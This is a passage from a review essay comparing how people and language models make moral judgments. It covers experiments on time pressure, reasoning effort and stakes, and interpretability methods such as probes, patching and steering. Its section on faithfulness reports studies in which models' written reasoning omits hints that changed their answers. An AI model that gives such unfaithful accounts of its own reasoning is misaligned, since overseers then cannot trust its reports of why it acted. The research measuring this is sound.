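| Neither text nor purpose | 7% | 6% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Text only | 52% | 67% |
| Both | 94% | 96% |

Time made almost no difference when text and purpose agreed. When they conflicted, people with more time followed the text more often. We can express this as the average difference that each consideration makes to the probability of a "yes". After the delay, for example, 67% and 96% saw a violation when the act broke the text, compared with 6% and 26% when it didn't, so breaking the text added about 0.66. Nunes and colleagues report these estimates from a regression on the same data:

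| | Under time pressure | After a forced delay |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of text | 0.476 | 0.657 |
| Effect of purpose | 0.386 | 0.242 |

Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people have a quick moral reaction to the case, and that time to reflect lets them override it and follow the wording.

The evidence that people give the text more weight after a delay is stronger than the evidence that they give the purpose less. In the researchers' analysis, which measured effects in odds instead of probabilities, only the change for text was significant (*p* < 0.001, against *p* = 0.23 for purpose). Extra weight on the text could explain both changes in the table, because it pushes people towards "yes" when an act breaks only the text and towards "no" when an act defeats only the purpose. In a later study with 1,204 people, the effect of text was again larger after a delay, and the fall in the effect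 of purpose was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068).

That study also varied how easily one could guess the rule's purpose. This affected people's answers even under time pressure and, if anything, had slightly less effect after the delay. Considering what someone should have known about a rule therefore doesn't seem to require slow reflection.

Time itself may not have caused the shift towards text. Only the delayed group reread the case and wrote a reason, and the wording of a rule is an easy reason to give. Engelmann and colleagues' participants took about three seconds per case, yet their answers when text and purpose conflicted nearly matched the delayed group's. They had more practice, but their results suggest that people can answer quickly without leaning towards purpose.

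### Telling a model to hurry

In Study 2A, Nunes and colleagues gave the time-pressure cases to the four models from their first experiment. They could not rush the models, so they only described the time limit. After each case, they added either "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or "Remember: you must reflect 15 seconds before answering". They left out the written explanation, which would have let the models reason in text, and accepted only one-token answers.

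If a model reproduces the published human results, its answers should follow the rule's text more often when the prompt mentions a delay, but if it applies the rule to the facts, its answers should be the same under both reminders. The table shows the share of "yes" answers in cases where the rule's text and purpose conflict.

| | Text only: hurry → delay | Purpose only: hurry → delay |
|---|---|---|
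| People | 52% → 67% | 43% → 26% |
| GPT-4o | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Llama 3.2 90B | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% → 70% | 46% → 49% (could be chance) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89% → 98% | 18% → 24% |

When an act broke only the text of a rule, Gemini and Claude shifted as people do. When an act defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini showed no clear change and Claude shifted in the opposite direction from people.

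Study 2B used the newer and cheaper models from Study 1B, with four system prompts and two ways of numbering the answers. This time the reminder affected every model. When the prompt mentioned a delay, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose, as people do after a real delay. Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini instead gave more weight to the purpose.

These shifts were much less stable than the effects of text and purpose. The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the four prompts and each of the two numberings. Text and purpose had significant effects in all six analyses. The reminder changed the weight of text in Claude 4.5 Haiku in only four, and it had a detectable influence in Qwen 3 in only two.

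Nunes and colleagues note that the human pattern was clearest among the smaller models and suggest that these may rely more on memorisation. But Study 2B collected several times as many answers per model as Study 2A, so it could detect smaller effects. Some of the difference between the studies may come from sample size rather than from the models.

The paper also reports a median correlation of 0.78 between the models' and people's average judgments in Study 2B. We can learn little about time pressure from these correlations, because a judge who ignored the reminder and always gave the average of the two human columns in the earlier table would have a correlation of about 0.985 with the eight human percentages.

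#### A mistake in the allocation

In the human experiment, participants under time pressure judged eight cases each and those with a forced delay judged four. Because of a coding mistake, Nunes and colleagues reversed these numbers for the models in both studies, giving four cases to the runs told to hurry and eight to those told to reflect. They don't believe this materially affected the results.

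That may be right, but the mistake makes the shifts harder to interpret. If previous answers remained in the conversation, as in the researchers' other experiments, a model told to reflect had more of its own answers to stay consistent with. If judging several cases in a row makes a model stick more closely to the wording, this alone would look like an effect of the delay. The mistake is less of a problem for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, because it could only have hidden an effect by cancelling it out. Comparing just the first answer in each run would remove the difference in length.

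#### When the pathway is open after all

A time limit described in the prompt can change a model's computation if the model is allowed to reason before answering. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models write less reasoning when the prompt conveys urgency, perhaps only because words like "quick" and "brief" occur in similar contexts. In Study 2B, GPT-5 Mini ran at its "minimal" reasoning setting, which may still allow some hidden text, so we can't rule out that the time limit affected its computation in this way.

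Wording about pressure can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to pressure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how steeply seven models discount money they would receive later. Wording about pressure made the discount rate 2.8 times as high in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as high when it followed an earlier round of the same questions. A stressful scenario that never mentioned pressure made the rate only 1.4 times as high, and this effect disappeared after the researchers removed responses that chose the same letter every time. The paper concludes that the models mostly treated a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

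### What would count against imitation or competence

Nunes and colleagues interpret a human-like shift as a possible sign of memorisation and the absence of a shift as a sign of competence. The experiment could count in a model's favour whatever the result, because a shift can be interpreted as resembling people and no shift as understanding the rule, so each interpretation should rule out some possible explanation.

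Imitation predicts that a model's answers will shift in the same direction as people's, while competence predicts no shift. The answers from Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini shifted in a different direction, which counts against both readings, at least as complete explanations. The most likely alternative is that the reminder affected their answers through some association unrelated to how people judge when hurried.

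A human-like shift is also ambiguous. Two of the system prompts in Study 2B instructed the model to act as a study participant. If a model in that role is told that it has four seconds, answering like a hurried participant is a reasonable way to follow its instructions and doesn't show that it misunderstands rules.

The absence of a shift is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's valid runs in Study 2A gave roughly 150 answers for each kind of case under each reminder. That would probably have been enough to reveal a shift as large as people's, but the study could easily have missed a shift half that size. The reminder may also have had no effect because any sentence placed after the case might have no effect on GPT-4o's answers, which would not be a sign of competence.

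Some further tests could separate these explanations:

| Test | Result that would count against a reading |
|---|---|
| Say that the time limit applies only to human participants | Against imitation, if the shift stays the same |
| Ask how hurried people would answer | Against imitation, if the prediction doesn't match the model's own shift |
| Replace the reminder with an irrelevant one, such as a note about the font | Against imitation, if it causes the same shift; against competence, if a model that ignored the time limit now shifts |
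| Put the time limit in the story, so that a visitor has four seconds to reach a choking child and keeps her shoes on | Against competence, if the verdict ignores this too |

A competent model ignores time when it is irrelevant and takes it into account when it matters, so the last test is especially important. All of these tests should use new cases, because a model that does well on the published ones may only remember this study rather than know how hurried people judge.

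### Giving a model more room to reason

The text models write before answering is comparable to thinking time. In Study 3, Nunes and colleagues removed the reminders and set reasoning effort to low, medium or high in five models available in July 2026. Each model completed 60 runs per setting and judged eight cases in each run.

Reasoning effort had no detectable effect in GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS 120B labeled more cases as violations at low effort than at medium or high, and the size of the difference depended on the kind of case. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high, whereas people relied more on the text after a delay. Both text and purpose still affected judgments in every model.

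The researchers conclude that most models can apply the concept of a rule fluently, without working through it in steps. They compare this with people, who may need only enough time to suppress a first reaction and might not change their answers further with more time. But the experiment supports the conclusion about models only if higher effort settings made them reason more. In a few extra runs, Sonnet 5 showed reasoning in just 3 of 24 high-effort answers.

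If that share is typical, Sonnet's result is hard to explain, because reasoning in one answer out of eight could lower the average effect of text by 0.1 only if text had almost no influence on those answers. Sonnet may have reasoned more often than the extra runs suggest. The trend could also be partly chance, since the overall test of whether effort changed the effect of text gave *p* = 0.027 and the researchers tested five models.

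Other work confirms that the reasoning-effort setting is a poor measure of how much a model reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens in its moral-judgment runs. Several low-effort configurations usually produced none. Even with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, the median could be in single digits, though Claude Haiku 4.5's was 639. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a study of two GPT-OSS models, describes the setting as an upper limit on reasoning. Raising that limit has no effect if the model would have stopped well before it anyway, as it may on an easy question.

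Switching reasoning off and on in the same model gives a stronger contrast. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses this design with 100 scenarios and five models, and examines whether "thinking mode" means the same thing for different companies. Studies like this should report how much the model wrote for each answer.

Researchers should also separate the amount of reasoning from its content. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) did this with two models that sometimes act against their own moral judgment when they have an incentive to. Before choosing, each model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with a limit of 512 tokens in both cases. Reasoning about the stakes brought the choices closer to the model's own judgment than restating the situation did. One model finished its reasoning within the limit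 only 8% of the time, compared with 90% for the other, so the effect sizes for the two models aren't comparable. An experiment on rules could similarly ask a model either to think about the rule's purpose or to repeat the facts.

### Raising the stakes

People may also decide for themselves how much thought a case deserves. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested whether people follow a simple rule when little is at stake and think harder when more is. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of two stories, each with low or high stakes, and gave the same stories to three older models.

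In the triage story, a doctor has ten patients in line, and the first is never the most seriously ill. Raising the stakes makes everyone's symptoms worse but keeps the difference between the first patient and the sickest the same. In the property story, a stranger offers Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue, $50,000 in one version and $5 million in another. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and how acceptable it would be to break it.

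| Average rating, low → high stakes | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: treat the first in line | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| Triage: treat someone else first | 4.2 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 6.5 → 6.3 |
| Property: turn the stranger away | 6.4 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Property: paint the doors | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 3.8 | 4.9 → 5.3 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

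Higher stakes made people more willing to break both rules. In the triage story, their preference reversed from treating the first patient to treating someone else. GPT-4's answers moved in the same direction on three of the four questions, but it always preferred following the rule. When asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first patient in line. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effects, and it gave usable ratings for at most a third of the triage questions. Mixtral's answers changed significantly only on whether Hank could paint the doors.

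Wu and colleagues take the human results as evidence that people switch to a more demanding way of judging when it is worth the effort. The ratings alone do not establish a switch, because someone who always weighs costs and benefits would also find it more acceptable to paint the doors for $5 million, when there is more money to share with the neighbours. The answers about how much Hank should pay the neighbours are better evidence. At high stakes, many people gave them about half of the money, as we would expect if they imagined a negotiation. At low stakes, the answers did not cluster around half, and more of the payments were small, just enough to cover the damage. GPT-4 suggested small payments in both versions.

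GPT-4's ratings also make people's ratings weaker evidence that people save effort when the stakes are low. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer with a single number, so it could not use more computation on the high-stakes story than on the low-stakes one. Its ratings still shifted in the same direction as people's on three questions. It may have learned this pattern from human writing, but its results show that a judge can respond to the stakes without deciding how hard to think.

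## Using the reasons that people and models give

Researchers can also ask people and models why they judged as they did. Their answers are evidence about the process only if whatever produced the verdict also shaped the reason. As with ratings, the reason may come after the verdict.

### How well people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with everyday theories about why people like things, rather than by observing their own thinking.

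Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then compared such explanations with outsiders' guesses. They varied several facts about a job applicant, such as her looks and her academic record. Participants reported how these facts had affected their opinions, and their reports were close to the guesses of people who had never seen the application. The reports and guesses were both mostly wrong, except about what made the applicant seem intelligent.

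Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that the shoppers may have told the truth. Someone who inspects stockings from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse will often end up with the last one. "It seemed the best" would then accurately describe the final step, but not why the last pair had an advantage.

Haidt's interviews about the siblings suggest that people can keep a moral verdict even when they have no reasons left for it, which he calls moral dumbfounding. In 2000, he and two colleagues challenged every reason that 30 students gave for their verdicts.

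Critics suspect that these students did have reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) argue that "incest is wrong" is itself a reason, and that an interviewer has no right to dismiss it. After they set aside people who held this view or doubted the story's assurances, almost none of those left condemned the siblings without a reason. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the siblings to two people who play Russian roulette and survive, since we would still blame them for the risk they took. However, Cillian McHugh and colleagues found that people who cite possible harm often don't apply the same principle to other risky activities, which makes it less likely that harm explains their verdict.

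Refuting a person's reason in an interview doesn't show that it played no part in their verdict, because people can also be influenced by bad reasons.

In a more controlled study, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) had participants judge pairs of harmful acts that differed in one respect, and asked those who judged the two acts differently to justify doing so.

| Principle that fits the verdicts | Share who gave an adequate justification |
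|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 81% |
| Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% |

Most people whose verdicts fit the third principle couldn't state it, so they can hardly have reasoned from it consciously. The 81% is weaker evidence for conscious reasoning, because participants had both acts in front of them and may have noticed the principle only when they had to explain their verdicts.

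### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 500 short cases from people and seven models. It also collected their reasons, which could be compared in 300 of the cases. Three leading models gave the same verdict as most of the human judges in 88% to 89% of the cases.

For everyday acts they considered wrong, human and model judges chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges shared by the number that either chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and truth, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two leading models. People disagreed with one another nearly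 as much as they disagreed with the models, while the leading models agreed with each other much more.

The difference was clearer when judges assessed excuses. In one case, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the human judges and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three humans called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the most common label was "irrelevant" among people (38%) and "morally wrong" among the leading models (57%).

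This could mean that models react to the theft while people consider whether it is relevant to the toll. But the judges had to choose a single label, and the theft is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. All the human answers came from five people with similar backgrounds. Machidon and colleagues do not treat any of these labels as causes of the verdicts.

### Reasons before and after the answer

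An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. Text written before the answer can affect it, but may only defend a choice that the model's internal activity already favours. One visible sign of this is that the model takes a side in the first third of its analysis, before examining the other side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a coding scheme for this sign.

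Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The models had to choose which of two groups to save, such as a boy or an elderly man. The researchers compared the reasons models gave when they reasoned step by step before choosing with those they gave when they chose first and then explained.

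The researchers drew up a list of 16 reasons from about 100 responses. Half concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives or the people who will contribute most in future, and half concern duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the reasons in each response. The table shows the published scores as percentages.

| | Reasons first | Answer first |
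|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reasons, all problems | 53% | 62% |
| Problems about age | 68% | 79% |
| Problems about fitness | 51% | 62% |
| Problems about social status | 48% | 55% |
| Problems about gender | 43% | 50% |
| Extra lives saved, out of those possible | 79% | 64% |

The paper's averages show reasoning before the answer split almost evenly between duties and outcomes, although its summary describes that reasoning as mainly duty-based. Duty-based reasoning was in the majority only for gender and, barely, social status. After the answer, reasoning shifted towards outcomes in all four kinds of problem.

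This shift is harder to interpret because the order also changed the choices, as the last row shows, so the reasons in the two columns are partly for different decisions. Models that answered first saved the larger group less often but appealed to outcomes more. The two results are compatible because a model can cite future contributions to justify saving one doctor instead of five criminals. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that answer first rely on learned associations with words like "doctor" and then construct a justification from outcomes. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

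More deliberation doesn't generally lead models to give duty-based reasons either. The researchers compared six models trained to reason at length with their closest ordinary counterparts, and the reasoning model gave more outcome-based reasons in five of the six pairs.

A fairer comparison takes both kinds of text from the same response, so that they concern the same verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* did this for eight models and 200 dilemmas. A judge model sorted the main argument in each text into types, such as arguing from values or from consequences. The type was the same before and after the verdict in 58% to 80% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% before the verdict to 16% after it, which is the same direction of change as in the trolley problems.

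Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because one judge model had to choose a single label for texts that often contain several arguments. For two of the eight models, the "reasoning" was a summary written by the provider's software. The rise in arguments from consequences is harder to dismiss as noise, since random labelling errors would not consistently shift the results in one direction. The paper attributes the rise to consequences being easier to defend in a short text for a reader. If so, a researcher who sees only the final explanation will overestimate how much the model considered consequences while reasoning.

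### Borrowed moral language

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the story of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Judge models then assigned each explanation to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and social order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6).

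The explanations were at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of responses. Roughly 20% of people are at those stages, and about half are at stage 4. The models' choices mostly fitted their explanations (Cramér's *V* was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage explanations for choices that the researchers considered typical of stages 3 and 4.

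Kohlberg's scheme is a poor basis for that last comparison. It scores how someone argues, and a person can argue for or against stealing the drug at any stage. A choice alone therefore doesn't indicate a stage, and whether it matches the reasoning depends on which choices the researchers assign to each stage.

The researchers call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and trace it to alignment training, the later training that rewards responses people approve of. The obvious test would compare the same models before and after that training, but the researchers instead used Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control. They describe its stage scores as lower, but its average in the paper's table is 5.33, above the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22). The type of training had no significant effect overall (*p* = 0.065). Kasat and colleagues also concede that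 their argument may be circular, because the highest stages closely resemble what alignment training rewards.

They also take it as a sign of empty rhetoric that the stages varied little between dilemmas. But "a life outweighs property" and "lying would deny her a choice" could both count as stage 5, although each responds to the details of a different case.

Models probably learned this vocabulary in training, just as people learn theirs from parents and teachers. We can't tell from the source of the words whether the considerations they name affected the choice.

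### Are the reasons any good?

Kilov and colleagues compared the quality of the reasons given by six models and by people. Respondents listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 assessors then saw pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these points.

On 12 published cases, every model did at least as well as lay people on all five points. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. On these, three models were significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. The chance that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response to the human one on this point, converted from the published estimates, fell from about 53% to 41%.

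The researchers selected the best human response to each case but used each model's first attempt, so "worse than humans" here means worse than a good human answer. They selected human responses this way in both experiments, so the selection doesn't readily explain the fall. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay respondents on any point, so either training in ethics adds little on such cases or the assessors couldn't recognise what it adds.

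Seth Lazar, a co-author of that study, has since defended a more favourable view in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). Zhu and Lazar reply to a different benchmark, MoReBench, which scores models' analyses of dilemmas against criteria written by human experts. Strong models satisfy only about 60% to 75% of these criteria, but Zhu and Lazar point out that the experts wrote lists while the models wrote essays. When three leading models wrote lists for 100 dilemmas, they covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the experts' lists.

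That correction seems fair, but it is also easy to do well at writing a list. Four small models covered 81% to 86% in their lists, although their essays scored only 53% to 58%. Points that only models listed also outnumbered points that only experts listed by more than two to one, and a longer list usually covers more.

Zhu and Lazar also had a model rewrite the 44% of expert criteria that it classified as too specific. With the new criteria, the average score of the models' original essays rose from 71% to 89%. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. Either small models analyse dilemmas almost as well as large ones, or the new criteria are so easy to meet that weaker essays also score highly.

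The two papers are compatible. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can list the relevant considerations when asked for them and still overlook one in a cluttered story. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

Ben, who copies the rating of the most similar past incident, shows why they can't. If his list also contained an explanation for each rating, he could copy an excellent paragraph about the purpose of the rule, and assessors would like it as much as anything Anna wrote. But for the muddy bicycle, he would copy an explanation that dirt matters and still give a rating of 1.

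### Testing whether reasons are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what affected the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers change something that should make no difference, find the answers that change as a result, and check whether the reasons given for those answers mention what was changed.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the stocking experiment on models. The researchers gave the models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)", and the models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions. Only one of 426 explanations for answers that followed this bias mentioned the pattern.

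Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that reason before answering in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

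Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in 53.9% of the answers it had swayed, but mentioned a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer in only 35.5% of the answers that hint had swayed. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so comparisons with the 2025 figures are rough at best.

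Where researchers look for the reasons also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses that followed a misleading hint and searched them for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answer alone is evidently a poor record of what the model wrote about. But the search words included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up in long reasoning by accident. A model can also mention a hint without relying on it. And Young counted every answer that matched the hint instead of the correct option, so some of these answers may have been mistakes that the hint did not cause.

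All these hints came with questions that have a correct answer, mostly in academic subjects, but the same design would suit moral cases. If a model finds an act more acceptable when told that someone felt remorse, we could check whether its reasons mention the remorse. We could do the same with people who judge the customer with the mistreated dog more strictly, since few would cite her cruelty as a reason for saying she broke a no-dogs rule.

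Researchers can also test a model by editing its reasoning. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning did not produce it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *RFEval* (2026) gave models reasoning that supported a wrong answer. A model's accuracy did not predict how much its answers depended on its reasoning (*r* = 0.09), so good performance does not guarantee that the written reasoning affects the answer.

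#### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests become less informative as models learn to resist hints. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models made such predictions with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated

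gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Across seven sets of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% among the 18 models. Among the question sets, it was lowest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that with equal numbers it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

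The principle can't explain both choices, though gender would. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain this pair. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, and repeated runs of two other models suggested that randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in prediction across all the questions.

Mayne and colleagues also compared models with outsiders, much as Nisbett and Bellows had done with their participants. They replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, so they contained some information that an outsider's did not. But most of the gain didn't depend on that information. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's.

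## Looking for the process inside the model

A model's stated reasons can leave out what affected its answer, but the answer has to come from activity inside the network. If the developer has published the network, researchers can record and change this activity. They can look for a proposed intermediate step, such as a judgment that the visitor defeated the purpose of the no-shoes rule, then remove or replace it and see whether the verdict changes.

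For each token, a language model holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has about 2,000 entries in small models. Each layer updates the hidden state through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process the information already there. An internal representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information about the input or the upcoming answer.

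### Reading a representation with a probe

A probe is a small program that predicts one fact from the hidden state. To build one for dirty feet, a researcher would run many vignettes through the model, half of them with dirty feet, and save the hidden state *h* for each. The researcher would then find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for dirty feet and negative for clean ones, and test them on new vignettes. The weights also define the direction along which the hidden states for "clean" and "dirty" lie furthest apart.

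Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, and at its best layer it classified all the test sentences correctly. The probes also did well at the first layer, where the model has hardly combined the words. Much of what they detect may therefore be vocabulary.

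A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. A model that decides only by checking for shoes could still carry information about dirty feet, since the vignette mentions them.

### Replacing activity from one run with activity from another

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model's internal activity affects its answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a visitor with filthy bare feet broke the rule, and 20% for a visitor with clean bare feet. A researcher runs the filthy-feet version and saves the output of one attention head. She then runs the clean-feet version but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the probability rises from 20% to 30%, this head's output alone can produce a quarter of the difference between the two cases.

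*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced this way of treating parts of a language model as mediators. The ten points are an indirect effect, as in the earlier analyses of ratings, but here the researcher sets the mediator instead of inferring its effect from differences between respondents. Only the mediator differs between the two clean-feet runs, so strictness can't explain the result. The order of steps is also known, because later layers can't affect earlier ones within a pass.

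Patching can show that an attention head affected the verdict, which we don't know about a wrongness rating. But we know what the rating is supposed to measure, and patching doesn't tell us what the head represents. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that results depend on which prompts researchers pair, how large a part they replace and how they score the answer. Patching therefore gives evidence that a part contributes to the verdict in one set-up, but it doesn't reveal the whole procedure.

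In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) used replacement to study Knobe's finding that people call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones. They gave 80 short stories to the pretrained and finetuned versions of three models. They then replaced the finetuned version's hidden state at one layer with the pretrained version's. The table shows how much more intentional the models rated harmful side effects than helpful ones, on a scale from 0 to 10.

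| | Pretrained | After later training | After later training, with the best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The difference among people was 3.15 in an earlier study with 22 participants and a quarter of the stories. Later training therefore brought all three models closer to people in this respect, although a pretrained model may also be worse at using a story to choose a number.

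Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers. Their method doesn't establish this, because the hidden state at layer 15 contains the results of all the layers before it. Replacing it undoes the later training's effect on the first 15 layers together. The replacement also removed more than the bias. The patched models' scores on some general tests moved towards those of the pretrained versions, and Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%.

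### Pushing activity along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction and *α* the strength of the push. Researchers can take *v* from a probe or compute it by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of text from the average for another. Tak and colleagues used this kind of steering to push models towards disgust. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes steering as a causal test of probes, since a direction that consistently changes the answer does more than passively reflect the input.

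But adding a steering vector to a model's activations can change its answer without recreating anything the model normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model moves from one task state to another. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors scaled to the size of a natural change had almost no effect.

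### Does moral judgment have components of its own?

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses all three methods to examine whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgment. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Some regard morality as a domain of its own, while others think moral judgment is one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct.

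They studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They first used 73 moral pairs, with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", to find the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers. Such a prompt is about morality, asks for a judgment of conduct and contains the word "morally", so the heads could be responding to any of these three features. Each explanation predicts different results when the prompts are varied.

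| What the heads respond to | Prediction with "morally" | Prediction without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | They matter more for moral cases than for other judgments of conduct | The same |
| Any judgment of conduct by a norm | They matter equally for moral and other norms, and less for mere descriptions | The same |
| The word "morally" | They matter for every kind of case | They hardly matter |

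To test these predictions, the researchers wrote 282 new pairs of short phrases. Each pair has a better and a worse version that differ in only one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Better / worse version |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Normative: prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Normative: etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
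| Normative: aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Normative: evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters mostly agreed: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. They then added "is morally" after each phrase in one prompt and "is" in another. The model's score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones.

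#### Why the controls matter

An early test shows how mismatched controls can make most heads look "moral". In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones, and on average a head's effect was 2.25 times as large. But the neutral prompts also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words. When the researchers compared moral pairs with other normative pairs that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03.

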